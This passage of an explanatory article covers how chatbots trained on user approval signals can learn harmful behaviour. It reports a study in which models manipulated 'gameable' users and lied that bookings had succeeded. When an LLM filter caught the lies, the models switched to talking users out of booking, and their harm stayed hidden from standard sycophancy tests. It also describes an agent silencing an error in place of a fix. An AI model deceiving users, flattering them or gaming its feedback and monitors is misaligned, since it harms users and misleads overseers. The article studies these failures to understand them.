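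To test whether the word "gullible" had given the answer away, Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment with other clues and made half the users gameable. When gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, the model learned to use the colour even faster. When the opening messages were identical and the model could tell users apart only by their later messages, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour in the four settings.

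### Safeguards that didn't hold

Williams and colleagues tried to reduce the harm by mixing in examples from two public safety datasets, up to 75% of the training data, but this did little. In the therapy setting it also made the harm harder to detect, because the model scored better on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity while its behaviour towards gameable users hardly changed.

Those tests were poor at finding the problem because a general test doesn't contain the profiles that trigger the behaviour. Training on gameable users often didn't change the scores, and when only 2% of users were gameable, the scores were the same as the original model's.

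They also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying that bookings had succeeded, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. The filter was shown the failed tool call and told to treat hiding an error as deception, but it still let many of these conversations through. Training then favours any behaviour that earns good ratings and that the filter fails to recognise as harmful.

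The experiment involved no real people, and its settings rewarded bad behaviour, with a tool that never worked and risky choices that always turned out to be enjoyable. Williams and colleagues wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how often it would. The result also depends on users who can be manipulated giving some sign of it, though people tell chatbots a lot about themselves.

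Annotators are safer than users in this respect. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. Memory and user profiles help a chatbot interpret requests, but they also help it learn which users will approve of which answers. GPT-4o's flattery was obvious within days because so many people saw it. If it had flattered only 2% of users, OpenAI's testers might never have seen it.

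### When does a reaction reflect a person's interests?

A programmer who keeps a model's edit has usually had some chance to see whether the code runs, and has to deal with the problems if the edit is bad. A friendly explanation may persuade them to try the edit, but it won't make the code work. Chatbot users can react to an answer with a heart before they have acted on it, and a chatbot can get that reaction just by changing how they feel. Feedback given in hindsight is more informative because users have had a chance to see how the answer worked out.

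So code that users keep is better evidence of a good response than a heart reaction, at least when problems show up quickly. Composer gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If it silenced the error message from a failing backup without fixing the backup, the user would keep the edit and not complain, and the training data would record a success. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer jobs, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. That will help only if users check the result. They may keep code they haven't read, and they may read less as they get used to an agent that is usually right.

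When someone asks for a joke or a bedtime story, a heart is a fairly good measure of the response, because enjoying it is most of what they wanted. Approval is a bad guide when the person also has a decision to make. The pharmacist wanted reassurance and would have rated it highly, but she also risked losing her job. Real conversations mix the two, as in relationship support, one of the areas where Meta's hearts increased most. A user may give a heart because the chatbot helped them through a bad evening or because it took their side in a quarrel they should have ended, and Meta records both the same way.

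Habit causes a similar problem for signals that don't measure approval, such as whether a user writes again within ten minutes. The user may do so because the conversation is useful, because the last answer was wrong, or because they talk to the chatbot every night. The company should want more of the same only if the conversation is useful.

### Could companies reward long-term satisfaction instead?

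OpenAI's first statement on the failed update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said the company would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This would address the right weakness, because someone who enjoys a flattering answer may regret the advice months later.

Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals, such as whether users stay, can be much harder to model than hearts. Users give a heart to a single reply, but they decide whether to come back after dozens of replies, and their work, holidays and competing products also affect that decision. This makes it difficult to connect a user's satisfaction in June to an answer from April.

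Suppose half of all new users return, and one better reply raises a person's chance of returning by 0.1 percentage points. A company would need nearly four million people who got the better reply, and as many who didn't, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If a new model raises the return rate by one percentage point, about 39,000 people in each group are enough. Long-term measures are therefore more practical for deciding whether to release a model than for scoring its answers during training. They also take time to collect. OpenAI's rollout lasted two days and Meta's tests of its characters lasted a week, which is too short to detect regret that develops later.

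A company can try to get around this by training on a quick signal that predicts the slow one, as Meta hoped to do with hearts, but Meta's own figures suggest this may achieve little. The 8% increase in the odds of staying was associated with a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of hearted replies, while the strongest version of RLUF raised that share by 0.028 points, from 0.1% to 0.128%. Even if hearts caused people to stay, that would raise the odds by only about 0.02%. Hearts may not be the cause, since people who already like a product probably give more hearts and use it longer. Han and colleagues report no effect of their tuned models on retention, and a chatbot that keeps saying goodbye might well reduce retention.

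Users who keep returning are not necessarily satisfied. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it paid attention to whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, because this showed that ChatGPT was useful enough to come back to. It added in the same post that spending less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. A person who has fixed their backup may not need to return for months, whereas one who has come to depend on a chatbot's reassurance returns every day. If the *Journal*'s account is right, the training that helped make GPT-4o sycophantic also increased the number of daily users, so rewarding return visits could have strengthened the sycophancy that OpenAI wanted to remove.

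A company could measure outcomes more directly by contacting a random sample of users some weeks after they asked for advice, and asking what they did and whether they would want the same advice again. Many wouldn't answer, and those who did might differ from the rest, as with any voluntary feedback. People also defend choices they have already made. But their answers would at least be about the outcome, and a chatbot couldn't improve the result just by ending its reply with a warmer goodbye.
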